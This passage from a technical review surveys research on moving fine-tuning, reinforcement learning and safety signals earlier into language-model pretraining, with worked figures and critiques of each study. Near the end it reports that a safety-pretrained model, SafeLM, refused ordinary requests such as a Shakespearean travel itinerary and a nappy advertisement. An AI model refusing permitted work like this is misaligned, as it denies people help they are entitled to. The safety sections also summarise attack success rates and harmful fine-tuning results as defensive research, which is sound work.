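The constant r₁ controls how quickly repeats lose their value. If it were 10, then 20 passes would be worth about 9.5 passes of fresh data, and 40 passes only 10.8. The general text keeps supplying fresh tokens, so the model keeps learning after further repeats of the scarce text add little. Larger models overfitted sooner, but they reached lower losses before overfitting.

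A developer can also relax the quality filter to get more text. In one of the Apple experiments, training on the best 1 per cent of web documents repeated them so often that the loss was 2.80 after 30 billion tokens. A larger set of slightly lower quality gave a loss of 2.33.

### Predicting when repetition becomes harmful

Most earlier scaling laws for repeated data cannot describe a test loss that falls and then rises. The researchers behind specialized pretraining split it into the loss on the training text and the gap between training and test losses:

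test loss = A · T^(−a) + C + G · T^g

T is the number of pretraining tokens, and every other value except A depends on the share of domain text. The first term falls as the model learns, while the last grows as it memorises. Suppose the formula is 2T^(−0.3) + 1 + 0.002T^(0.7), with T in billions. The test loss is then 1.55 after 100 billion tokens, 1.46 after 400 billion and 1.50 after a trillion. A higher share of domain text speeds up both learning and overfitting. The researchers fit another power law to the improvement from fine-tuning, so they can estimate the final loss for each share.

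The best share therefore falls as training gets longer. On MusicPile, 10 per cent was best for runs under 30 billion tokens but began to do harm at about 50 billion. Five per cent was then best until about 240 billion, when 2 per cent became best. The law, fitted to smaller shares and shorter runs, predicted the change to 5 per cent at 70 billion tokens and the change to 2 per cent at 280 billion, so it is useful for choosing a mixture but not exact.

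Findings also differ on what triggers overfitting. Sedova and colleagues found that it depended only on the number of passes. In the MusicPile runs, however, a 10 per cent share became harmful after about 17 passes, while a 5 per cent share was still among the best after 33, so dilution seems to matter too. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* cites another complicating result, in which repeating a medium-sized set moderately often did more harm than repeating a smaller set more often.

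When specialized data is scarce, it can be better to add it late in pretraining. When the researchers cut MusicPile to 30 million tokens, including it from the start helped in a 40-billion-token run, but the benefit shrank in longer runs and could become a loss. It worked better to pretrain on general text for 180 billion tokens and then mix in 1 per cent music for the last 20 billion, which meant about seven passes over the music data. With only 3 million tokens of music, even starting this late repeated the data too much.

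The benefit also depends on how much text from the domain is already in the general pretraining data. In an English-to-Japanese translation experiment, the gain from including translations in pretraining rose from about 2 per cent to about 5 per cent as the share of ordinary Japanese text fell from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The gain should therefore be smaller for a company whose documents resemble ordinary web pages.

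### Timing when the amount of data is fixed

Specialized models saw the domain text many more times than ordinary ones, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of timing. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) gave each model one pass over a music dataset and varied how much of that pass came during pretraining. They used models with 135 million parameters, pretrained on about 10 billion tokens. The more music they moved into pretraining, the worse the models predicted music right after post-training.

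The order reversed after further fine-tuning on chemistry. Models that had seen more of the music data early now predicted it better, because they had forgotten less. When Feng and colleagues continued post-training until it stopped helping, early exposure barely changed the immediate result but still reduced later forgetting. A developer who tests a model only right after post-training would miss this benefit.

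They found similar protection when the post-training data was FLAN. This result is more relevant to when to introduce instruction data, although they measured loss on held-out examples, not the quality of answers. Late data gives the best result for a fixed number of examples if nobody will train the model again, but the finding suggests that some early exposure may help the model keep what the developer taught it if customers later fine-tune it.

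### When a smaller model pays for itself

Specialized pretraining initially takes much more computation than fine-tuning an existing model. The researchers argue that it can still take less overall if a 1-billion-parameter model performs as well as a 3-billion-parameter one, because the smaller model needs less computation each time someone uses it. They estimate the break-even point at about 1 trillion tokens served.

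The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token for training, and a third of that for serving, allows a rough check.

| Operations | 1B model with specialized pretraining | Existing 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 200 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²¹ | Already paid for |
| Five fine-tuning passes over 300 million tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Serving one token | 2 × 10⁹ | 6 × 10⁹ |

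The small model takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ more operations to train and saves 4 × 10⁹ operations on each token served. It therefore breaks even after about 0.3 trillion tokens, less than a third of the published estimate. A service that handles a million exchanges a day, each 1,000 tokens long, would reach that point in about 10 months, compared with nearly three years under the published estimate.

Model size may explain part of the difference. The researchers made their "3B" model by doubling the number of layers in the 1B model, which would give it closer to 2 billion parameters if nothing else changed. The saving per token would then be half as large, and break-even would come at 0.6 trillion tokens. Trial runs would delay it further. With a true 3B model, five full pretraining runs to compare the five mixtures would move break-even to about 1.5 trillion tokens. Avoiding these runs is one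 reason a law that predicts the best mixture is valuable. Hardware efficiency probably makes break-even come sooner, since serving often uses processors less efficiently than training does.

A bigger problem is that the 3B model in the experiment was trained on only 200 billion tokens, the same as the small one. Companies can download models trained on trillions, and the experiment does not show that a specialized 1B model would match one of those. Even against the weaker 3B model, the small one outperformed it only on proofs. On chemistry it closed less than a quarter of the gap, so a company that chose it to save money would get a worse model.

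Including fine-tuning data from the start of pretraining suits organisations that already pretrain small models, or can pay someone to do it, and that have hundreds of millions of tokens from an unusual field and expect to use the model heavily. Anyone who can only fine-tune a finished model through a provider cannot use this method. Neither can a company that starts from an open-weight model, but it can continue training the model on a mixture of general and domain text. If the documents change every few months, repeated pretraining would be hard to justify.

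### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Specialized pretraining is meant to make good use of scarce data by including it in a long pretraining run. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that lengthening the run can itself make the final model worse. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining on the same data, tuning the learning rate for the new task each time.

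Springer and colleagues studied a base model that kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After instruction tuning on Anthropic-HH, a dialogue dataset, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 per cent worse on AlpacaEval and about 2 per cent worse on ARC than the one from 2.3 trillion. Its overall performance was about the same as that of a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. When they trained the model to handle images instead, longer pretraining still improved its performance on the new task but made it lose more of its general abilities.

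The problem appeared in OLMo-1B beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. The team did not see it in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. If the problem depends on this ratio, the larger model would reach the same point at 17.5 trillion tokens. The specialized models were trained on 200 tokens per parameter, so the two sets of results do not conflict.

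Springer and colleagues' explanation is that a model becomes more sensitive to any change in its parameters as pretraining continues. They added random noise of a fixed size to small models and found that it did more damage to those that had trained for longer. A simplified linear network shows why this could happen. Learning a new feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also gives the noise another part of the network to disturb, which raises the loss by 2dγ²σ. Here d is the width of the network and γ the size of the noise. The feature therefore helps only if

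σ > 2dγ²

The network learns strong features first. If 2dγ² is 0.2, learning a feature of strength 0.5 lowers the final loss by 0.15, but learning a later one of strength 0.1 raises it by 0.01. Springer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned small models at a fixed learning rate, although fine-tuning is not random noise. Tuning the rate for each checkpoint helped with some tasks but not others. A lower rate protects old abilities, but it can stop the model from learning the new task well.

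### Length or learning rate

The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so later checkpoints had both more training and a lower rate. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue that the lower rate causes much of the damage. They explain this through sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss curves as the parameters change. For a simple loss of ½sx², where s is the sharpness, a training step with learning rate η turns x into (1 − ηs)x. If s is greater than 2/η, x grows in magnitude with each step and training becomes unstable. A high learning rate therefore keeps the model out of very sharp regions, while lowering the rate lets it enter them, and there the same fine-tuning step does more harm.

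SmolLM3 is a useful test because its learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining. Its estimated sharpness also stayed flat, then rose quickly when the developers lowered the rate, and forgetting after fine-tuning rose at the same time. Rofin and colleagues recommend fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate that still teaches the task, but they concede that their evidence is partly correlational.

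Learning rate decay probably does not fully explain the fragility. In experiments with small models, Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero by the end of every run, and longer runs still produced more fragile models. But a longer run with a gradual decline also spends more steps at low rates, so this comparison does not fully separate the effect of decay from that of run length.

Changing the learning rate schedule seems to help. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, models with 1 and 8 billion parameters did better after SFT if the learning rate had stayed constant during pretraining, even though models with a declining rate could perform better before SFT. How training moves to the new data also matters. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) revisits OLMo-1B and finds that overtraining does less damage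 when fine-tuning shifts gradually from the pretraining loss to the instruction loss, and that constant replay also helps.

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that longer pretraining made OLMo less stable when fine-tuned on GSM8K, meaning small disturbances could lead to quite different final models. This fits with greater sensitivity but does not measure how well the models performed.

The learning rate also limits what the specialized pretraining results can show. The experiment used a schedule designed for 2 trillion tokens but stopped after 200 billion, when the rate was still about 98 per cent of its peak. Production models usually go through a full decay before fine-tuning. Nobody has shown whether a full decay would increase or reduce the advantage of early domain data, or whether adding the data during the decay would work just as well.

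### The instruction-tuning check in DAiSy

*DAiSy* cites the overtraining study as a reason to check whether better pretraining data still helps after instruction tuning. This check tests the choice of web text. It cannot confirm or refute the overtraining effect, which appeared at 2,500 tokens per parameter, because *DAiSy*'s 720-million-parameter models all trained on 33.6 billion tokens, or about 47 per parameter.

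With the test questions as plain text, one of *DAiSy*'s models scored 5.0 points higher than uniform sampling before tuning and 3.9 points higher after five passes over the Tülu 3 instruction data. With the same questions in a chat format, its lead was 3.7 points. *DAiSy*'s best model had a small lead over the strong filtered dataset in the chat format but was 0.3 points behind with plain prompts. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences this small may be noise.

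The extra passes also made some results worse. Loss on new instruction examples was lowest after two or three passes and then rose, while loss on educational web text rose with every pass. But scores on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, kept improving with each pass. These scores were about the same whichever web text the models had trained on.

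## Reinforcement learning on unfinished base models

Most of the experiments so far moved data to an earlier stage but kept the next-token loss. Reinforcement learning usually comes last, when a model already gets enough answers right for training to reinforce them. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, Harvard, 2026) tested whether it has to come last by applying RLVR directly to checkpoints saved throughout a pretraining run.

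### Three routes from each checkpoint

The main model had 1 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens. About 60 per cent of the text was selected web pages and FLAN, 20 per cent was mathematics, 7 per cent was Wikipedia and 5 per cent was scientific papers. This was an earlier version of Olmo 3's midtraining mixture, so even the earliest checkpoints had trained on some instruction data and far more mathematics than an ordinary web corpus contains. Bansal and colleagues also pretrained two variants, a 1-billion-parameter model with 10 billion extra tokens of mostly mathematical text and a 4-billion-parameter model on the original mixture.

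They then trained separate copies of each checkpoint in different ways.

| Route | What the copy learned from |
|---|---|
| SFT alone | One worked solution to each problem |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Its own answers, scored by their final result |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | Worked solutions, then its own answers to the same problems |

The problems came from OpenMathInstruct, which contains problems modeled on the school mathematics of GSM8K and the harder competition problems of the MATH benchmark. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote 32 answers to each problem and received a reward for each correct one, with a small extra reward for using the right format. Each run continued until the model stopped improving.

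### Gains after 4 billion tokens

After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the model solved about 2 per cent of GSM8K problems at the first attempt. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 18 per cent. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone beat SFT alone on first attempts and did about as well as the two combined.

A success rate of 2 per cent can be enough because the method compares several attempts at the same problem, and the model learns about correctness whenever some succeed and others fail. If each of 32 attempts had a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 48 per cent (1 − 0.98³²), so about half the problems would give the model something to learn from.

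The earliest results depend on the random seed, however. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve, and the 18 per cent figure comes from a successful one. The training rewards of a good run and a bad one looked almost identical, so a developer would need separate test problems to tell them apart.

How reinforcement learning compares with SFT also depends on how many worked solutions are available. OpenMathInstruct has about 23 per problem, and SFT on all of them beat reinforcement learning when the model had 8 or 32 attempts at each problem. Adding reinforcement learning after this larger SFT stage gave the best first-attempt score. Reinforcement learning alone is therefore most attractive where answers are easy to check but good solutions are scarce.

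### Why data mattered more than size

On MATH, reinforcement learning alone scored below the full route throughout the 50-billion-token run. The 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than the small one before reinforcement learning but gained no more from it. The small model gained much more from reinforcement learning when it was pretrained with extra mathematical text, matching SFT alone and coming closer to the full route. The extra text increased pretraining compute by 20 per cent, while using the larger model quadrupled it.

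But the extra text was similar to the test, as it included about 1.1 billion tokens of synthetic solutions to MATH-style problems. Pretraining had therefore supplied the kind of worked solutions that the reinforcement learning stage did without. The result supports early reasoning data, which Akter and colleagues tested at Nvidia, as much as it supports early reinforcement learning.

Experiments on six model families in *PRISM* (2026) also suggest that data matters. Midtraining raised the average on six benchmarks by 14 to 18 points, and reinforcement learning added another 8 to 12. Without midtraining, reinforcement learning was much less effective and left most models near zero on AIME.

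### What pass@k measures

Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model writes n answers to a problem and c are correct, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With four answers, one of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

The measure can separate two kinds of improvement. The invented example below shows the chance of solving each of two problems in one attempt.

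| Model | Problem A | Problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 90% |
| After sharpening | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |
| After expansion | 80% | 10% | 45% | 98% |

Both trained models score 45 per cent on the first attempt. The sharpened model became more reliable on a problem it could already solve but can no longer solve the other, while the expanded model improved on both.

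Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current RLVR only sharpens the base model, making it more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. Their trained models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models solved more when k was large. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained counterpart at k = 128. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. When the researchers read the base model's correct answers to 25 GSM8K problems that it rarely solved, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

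### Whether SFT causes the narrowing

Bansal and colleagues attribute the drop in pass@32 during reinforcement learning to the SFT that usually precedes it. In their GSM8K tests, SFT greatly raised pass@32, and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly while still raising pass@1. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model checkpoint raised both. They suggest that a model explores less when it has already been trained on solutions to the same problems. However, both methods ended with about the same pass@32, so much of the contrast arises because SFT had already raised pass@32 before reinforcement learning began.

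There is also direct evidence against the explanation. In their mathematics tests, Yue and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to finished base models with no SFT, and coverage still narrowed. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way and tested it on 120 AIME problems.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
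|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

Bansal and colleagues tested only up to k = 32, where this model would also have appeared to expand, so their experiment cannot show that direct reinforcement learning avoids the problem. SFT may still make the problem worse, and worked solutions in a finished base model's pretraining data might have a similar effect.

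Zhang and colleagues also looked for the source of the gain. They let the base model write each answer but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was about 4 per cent of the time. This recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain in pass@1 and solved 67.5 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts, more than the trained model did, but it required running both models for every token. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35 per cent of the gain. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from a few token choices, and a developer may be able to keep it without losing so much variety.

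The main obstacle to adding ability through reinforcement learning is that a problem the model never solves gives no reward. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can still improve on the separate steps it sometimes gets right, then combine them into solutions the base model did not produce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable curriculum can help a model learn to solve problems it previously could not. In *PRISM*, one model gradually learned to solve prompts it had failed at the start of reinforcement learning. The evidence that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities is strong for standard training on mathematics, but it does not show that every form of reinforcement learning has this limit.

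### Loss of other abilities

Bansal and colleagues found that SFT lowered the average score on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. The SFT learning rate was 40 times as high, so larger parameter changes, as well as the type of training, may explain the difference. In InstructGPT, by contrast, reinforcement learning without the pretraining term damaged reading comprehension more than SFT had.

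They also combined the two methods by calculating an SFT update and a reinforcement learning update at each step and applying the average. This preserved the general scores and gave the best pass@32 of any approach that used one solution per problem, but pass@1 was lower than with either method alone. Training on worked solutions therefore does not have to damage other abilities, at least when it is combined with reinforcement learning.

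### Rewarding thoughts that help prediction

RLVR needs problems with checkable answers, and most pretraining text has none. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use the text itself as the check. Their model reads the beginning of a document, writes a thought, and then predicts the next token. The reward for thought c is

r(c) = log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, c) − log p̄(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

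Here xₜ is the actual next token, p is the model's prediction after the thought, and p̄ is a prediction without it. If the thought raises the token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is about −0.69.

The prediction without a thought comes from a second copy of the model, whose parameters move 0.1 per cent of the way towards the current model's after each step. A copy that never changed would become too easy to outperform, while one that always matched the current model would push the reward towards zero.

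The model writes 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each for one randomly chosen token in each document. Training makes the thoughts with above-average rewards more likely. If four thoughts earned −0.8, −0.6, −0.5 and −0.3, it would reinforce the last two, because they did less harm than average. The updates apply only to the thoughts, and there is no ordinary next-token loss. In one published example, a news report about a school ornament competition breaks off at "The four winning classes will", and the model suggests in its thought that the article will now explain what the winners receive or how the ornaments will be displayed.

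### The 19 per cent gain and its baselines

The main experiment started from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a finished base model. One copy trained with RLP on 1 billion tokens of documents, and another continued ordinary pretraining on the same tokens. The scores are averages over mathematics and science tests.

| Model | Before post-training | After SFT and RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 30.32 | 39.34 |
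| Ordinary continued pretraining | 30.85 | 39.90 |
| RLP | 36.03 | 42.51 |

RLP raised the base model's average by 5.7 points, which matches the reported relative gain of 19 per cent. The published mathematics averages were calculated by dividing the sum of five scores by six, but the relative gain is still 19 per cent after correcting this.

RLP's lead over ordinary continued pretraining fell from 5.2 points to 2.6 after post-training, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe the gains as compounding. In a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model, RLP's lead over the baseline fell from 18.5 points to 2.8. The advantage that remains after SFT and RLVR is still useful.

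The 1-billion-token comparison did not match compute, because only RLP had to generate thoughts. A separate test tried to match it by comparing RLP on 170 million tokens with ordinary training on 6 billion tokens from the same dataset. RLP averaged 43.36 and ordinary training averaged 38.04. This is the best evidence that RLP's gains come from more than extra compute, although the baseline may have been weak. The baseline's learning rate peaked at 0.000001, about a two-hundredth of the rate at the start of Olmo 3's midtraining. In the 1-billion-token test, ordinary training also lowered the MMLU score from 50 to 42, and RLP beat ordinary training by only about 1 point in mathematics.

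One experiment applied RLP to a checkpoint of the Nemotron model taken after 4 trillion tokens, a fifth of the way through pretraining. The mathematics average rose from 21.9 to 50.1. The MMLU score rose only from 11.6 to 13.1, well below the 25 expected from guessing, so the model often failed to give a usable answer. Part of the gain in mathematics may come from learning to present an answer. The experiment also had no baseline with ordinary training from the same checkpoint.

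### Predicting a whole sentence

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, apply a similar idea at Tencent, but their model predicts the next sentence or a missing one. A second language model gives a reward of 1 if the prediction means the same as the beginning of the real continuation, and 0 otherwise. This allows for different wording, which RLP's reward does not, but it gives no credit for a partly correct prediction and requires extra compute to run the judge. The model also still needs SFT on instruction data first. On a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, the method raised MMLU from 77.8 to 80.8 and AIME 2024 from 20.6 to 27.2. After RLVR, the AIME lead was 2.3 points. Li and colleagues did not compare the method with ordinary training on the same text using equal compute, so their evidence is weaker than Nvidia's. Despite its similar name, the "Pre-train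 Space RL" of Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trains finished Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and leaves the question out of the update.

### The cost of generating text

Ordinary pretraining can process all the tokens in a document in parallel, but a model has to write a thought one token at a time. In Nvidia's timing test, an RLP step took 2.25 times as long as an SFT step, even though RLP used just one position per document. Using every position would multiply the number of thoughts by the length of the document. Shorter thoughts would take less time to generate, but limiting them to 64 tokens reduced the average score to 11.5, far below the untrained model's 34.0.

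In the Harvard experiments, SFT took a few hours, while pretraining and reinforcement learning each took several days. In a separate test, reinforcement learning with 5 attempts per problem eventually reached about the same accuracy as with 64, using much less compute.

Bansal and colleagues trained each route until it stopped improving and did not match compute, so an early checkpoint might have gained more from spending the same compute on further pretraining. They also did not resume pretraining after reinforcement learning, so nobody knows whether the model would keep the new skill through the remaining tokens. The results show that an unfinished model can learn from reinforcement learning, but they don't yet give a developer a reason to interrupt pretraining for it.

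### Instruction following and human preferences

Mathematics suits early reinforcement learning unusually well because a program can identify a correct answer even when only one of 32 attempts is right. A program can't check replies to open-ended requests this way, and RLHF is difficult because a very early checkpoint can rarely write replies worth ranking. None of the main experiments here tested whether a model became better at following users' instructions.

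Some evidence from finished base models is encouraging. *RLSR* (2025) rewards a model when its response is close in meaning to one written by a person, and reports better instruction following than SFT on the same data. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) has base models write out their reasoning before they reply, then trains them against a preference-based reward model, which produced good chat models without SFT. Neither study shows that the same would work halfway through pretraining.

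*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, is the closest test of preferences during pretraining. It divides documents into pieces of 128 tokens and has a post-trained model judge several continuations of each passage, including the original text, a rewritten version and the new model's own attempts. DPO then trains the new model on the best and worst of these. When a pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter model was trained further this way, its continuations won up to 86.3 per cent of quality comparisons with those from ordinary pretraining. The gains were smaller when training started from scratch. At first, the model's own attempts are too poor to be useful, so it has to learn from the original and rewritten text. The preferences also come from another language model, and the main tests measure how well the new model continues a passage, not how well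 it carries out requests.

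## Safety and preference signals during pretraining

Developers can apply preferences during pretraining by judging the training text instead of a model's answers. They can then remove the bad text, rewrite it, or keep it with a label so that the model learns to tell it apart from the rest.

### Marking text as good or bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared five ways of using such judgments and found that conditional training worked best overall. In this method, a classifier scores every sentence, for example by how likely it is to be offensive. A program then puts a special "good" token before each sentence with an acceptable score and a "bad" token before each of the others. The model trains on the marked text with the ordinary next-token loss. When someone uses the model, the program begins the output with the "good" token,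 so the model writes the kind of text that followed this token in training. The sentences and scores below are invented, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Sentence | Probability of being offensive | Token placed before it |
|---|---|---|
| The council met on Monday. | 0.01 | good |
| Only an idiot would support its plan. | 0.85 | bad |
| The vote is in June. | 0.01 | good |

The model still trains on the second sentence, so it can learn from the whole corpus without imitating all of it.

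Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens and tried to reduce offensive language, personal information and badly formatted Python code. The average toxicity score of the models' text was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. Filtering out the worst documents also worked well, but it harmed general ability the most in two of the three tasks. Conditional training slightly improved scores on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but made the models worse at writing working programs and slightly worse at predicting text written by GPT-3. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), suggests that the GPT-3 text was unfamiliar because it contained no "good" or "bad" tokens.

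To test whether the same signal works later, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models after 50 or 90 per cent of pretraining and used conditional training for the rest. The score for personal information, where lower is better, was 0.0013 with marked text throughout, 0.0018 with marked text only in the last half and 0.0023 with it only in the last tenth. All the models trained on the same text in the same order, but the late models had far less marked text, and they conclude that the outcome depends closely on the quantity of feedback. Separating timing from quantity would require another model with marked text only in the first half.

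The classifier that marked the training text also scored the results, so the models may have partly learned its quirks. Conditional training made the models more resistant to adversarial prompts, but their scores were still getting worse when the test ended after ten rounds.

Marking text adds little computation when the classifier is much smaller than the model being trained. The toxicity classifier was about as large as the models, so by the usual rule it added about a third to the training computation. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the same classifier would add only about 0.5 per cent.

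### Rewriting harmful text

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined several methods in SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on about 600 billion tokens. Two classifiers scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), and the team used the higher of the two scores. For text that scored 1 to 3, a language model wrote new versions that explained the danger or the history. For example, it turned the caption of a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. From text that scored 4 or 5, the team made dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, along with articles that teach the same moral lessons.

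The team also inserted a warning token at random points in harmful text. When the model generates text, a method called SafeBeam takes several possible continuations, discards the half most likely to lead to the warning token, and keeps the most probable of the rest.

The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts for which a model produced harmful content. It was 44 per cent for an ordinary base model and 11 per cent for SafeLM, the safety-pretrained one. After instruction tuning that included refusals, the rate was close to zero for both. Fine-tuning on GSM8K's harmless mathematics problems then raised the ordinary model's rate to 38.8 per cent, but SafeLM's only to 8.4 per cent.

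The table shows the effect of adding the changes to the data one at a time, without the warning tokens. Ability is the average score on nine standard benchmarks.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after GSM8K fine-tuning | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% | – |
| Moral education added | 20.0% | 42.9% |

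Training only on the safest text made the model less safe, perhaps because it never learned how to respond to harmful content. Adding warning tokens during pretraining lowered the rate to about 8 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent when they were introduced only in fine-tuning.

Average ability barely changed. The experiment varied the amount of safety data as well as its timing. SafeLM drew on a collection of 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, and the ordinary model had nothing comparable at any stage. The results are good evidence for using much more safety data than usual, but weaker evidence that it has to come early, because no model trained on the same material in a long late stage.

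The evidence on over-refusal is mixed. SafeLM did not refuse more often on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, although Maini and colleagues concede a modest loss of helpfulness elsewhere. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, found a larger problem. SafeLM scored 13.1 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, compared with 27.4 for an ordinary model trained on a sixth as many tokens. SafeLM also refused to write a travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare and an advertisement for nappies. The two models' post-training differed, which may explain part of the gap.

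### Starting after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same methods and model size to study timing. Three models trained only on safe text until the rewritten text, refusals and warning tokens began, after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of the 600 billion tokens. A fourth trained only on safe text throughout. The table shows which start worked best. In ordinary decoding, the program chose each token at random from the ten most likely.

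| Test | Best start, ordinary decoding | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on GSM8K | About 20% | 0% |
| Optimised adversarial prompts | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam depends on the model predicting the warning token accurately, and starting early gives the model more practice. Supporting this explanation, a simple linear classifier could separate safe from harmful text more accurately from the models' internal states when the interventions started earlier, especially with warning tokens. For ordinary decoding, Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning language and general knowledge first, but they did not test this. The case for starting SafeBeam's training immediately does not hold for the adversarial prompts.

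Starting earlier also meant more safety data, since the new mixture covered 600, 480 or 240 billion tokens. Sam and colleagues reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of safety data. So more is not always better, but there could still be a best amount that has little to do with timing. Each start also seems to have had only one pretraining run, so small differences may be noise. In all three runs the safety data continued to the end of pretraining, so the experiment does not test whether a model would stay safe if that data stopped earlier.

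Starting later may also reduce the model's general ability. The average ability score was 37.2 per cent with a start at 0 per cent of pretraining, 36.7 at 20 per cent and 35.6 at 60 per cent. Scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 12.7 per cent with the earliest start to 5.8 per cent with the latest. Under ordinary decoding, models with earlier starts were also slightly more willing to answer harmless requests.

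### Regular safety verdicts

SafeLM's warning tokens appear at random, so one can come before the harmful passage it refers to. In June 2026, Li, Tang and colleagues proposed Safety Reflection Pretraining, which puts a short verdict after every segment of up to 100 words. A small classifier labels each segment "Safe" or "Unsafe", with a category such as violence for unsafe text. The end-of-document token follows each unsafe verdict, which teaches the model to stop. The SFT responses also contain verdicts, starting with one on the user's request.

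The team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, with verdicts in pretraining, post-training, both or neither. The table gives attack success rates on two tests.

| Verdicts in | Response already begun harmfully | Optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Both stages | 7.5% | 1.6% |

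Post-training accounts for most of the improvement. Verdicts in pretraining alone did not help, probably because SFT without verdicts taught the model to stop writing them. Pretraining verdicts were useful when post-training also included them, and they made the habit of writing verdicts harder to remove through harmful fine-tuning. They also raised the share of unsafe responses that the model identified from 80.4 to 91.2 per cent, with slightly more false alarms. Models with verdicts only in post-training improved rapidly at this task as they grew from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, so the advantage of pretraining verdicts may be smaller in large production models.

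The model's general ability changed little. It averaged 46.8 on six general benchmarks, compared with 47.6 for the ordinary model, and its IFEval score rose slightly. However, the protection against fine-tuning depends on the provider controlling both the fine-tuning data and how each reply begins. With about 30 of the provider's examples mixed into the customer's data, and a marker at the start of each reply to prompt a verdict, the attack success rate was 0 after harmless fine-tuning and 7 per cent after harmful fine-tuning. Without these measures, which nobody can enforce on an open-weight model, the rates were 20.8 and 79.5 per cent.

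Li, Tang and colleagues also show why removing harmful text may not be enough. They invented a world of drugs and effects in which a model may describe a drug's side effects but must refuse to name a drug that causes a chosen harm. After they removed every example that led from a harm to a drug, the model still gave the forbidden answer in 30.6 per cent of tests, because it had learned from harmless examples to reason from effects to drugs. Removing every mention of a harmful effect nearly solved the problem, but general accuracy fell from 73.5 to 53.9 per cent. Part of that drop came from the test itself, which asked about side effects. With verdicts, the model gave the forbidden answer in 7.6 per cent of tests, and its accuracy was 75.0 per cent. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) instead adds documents about how AI systems behave.

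### Refusals in the first few tokens

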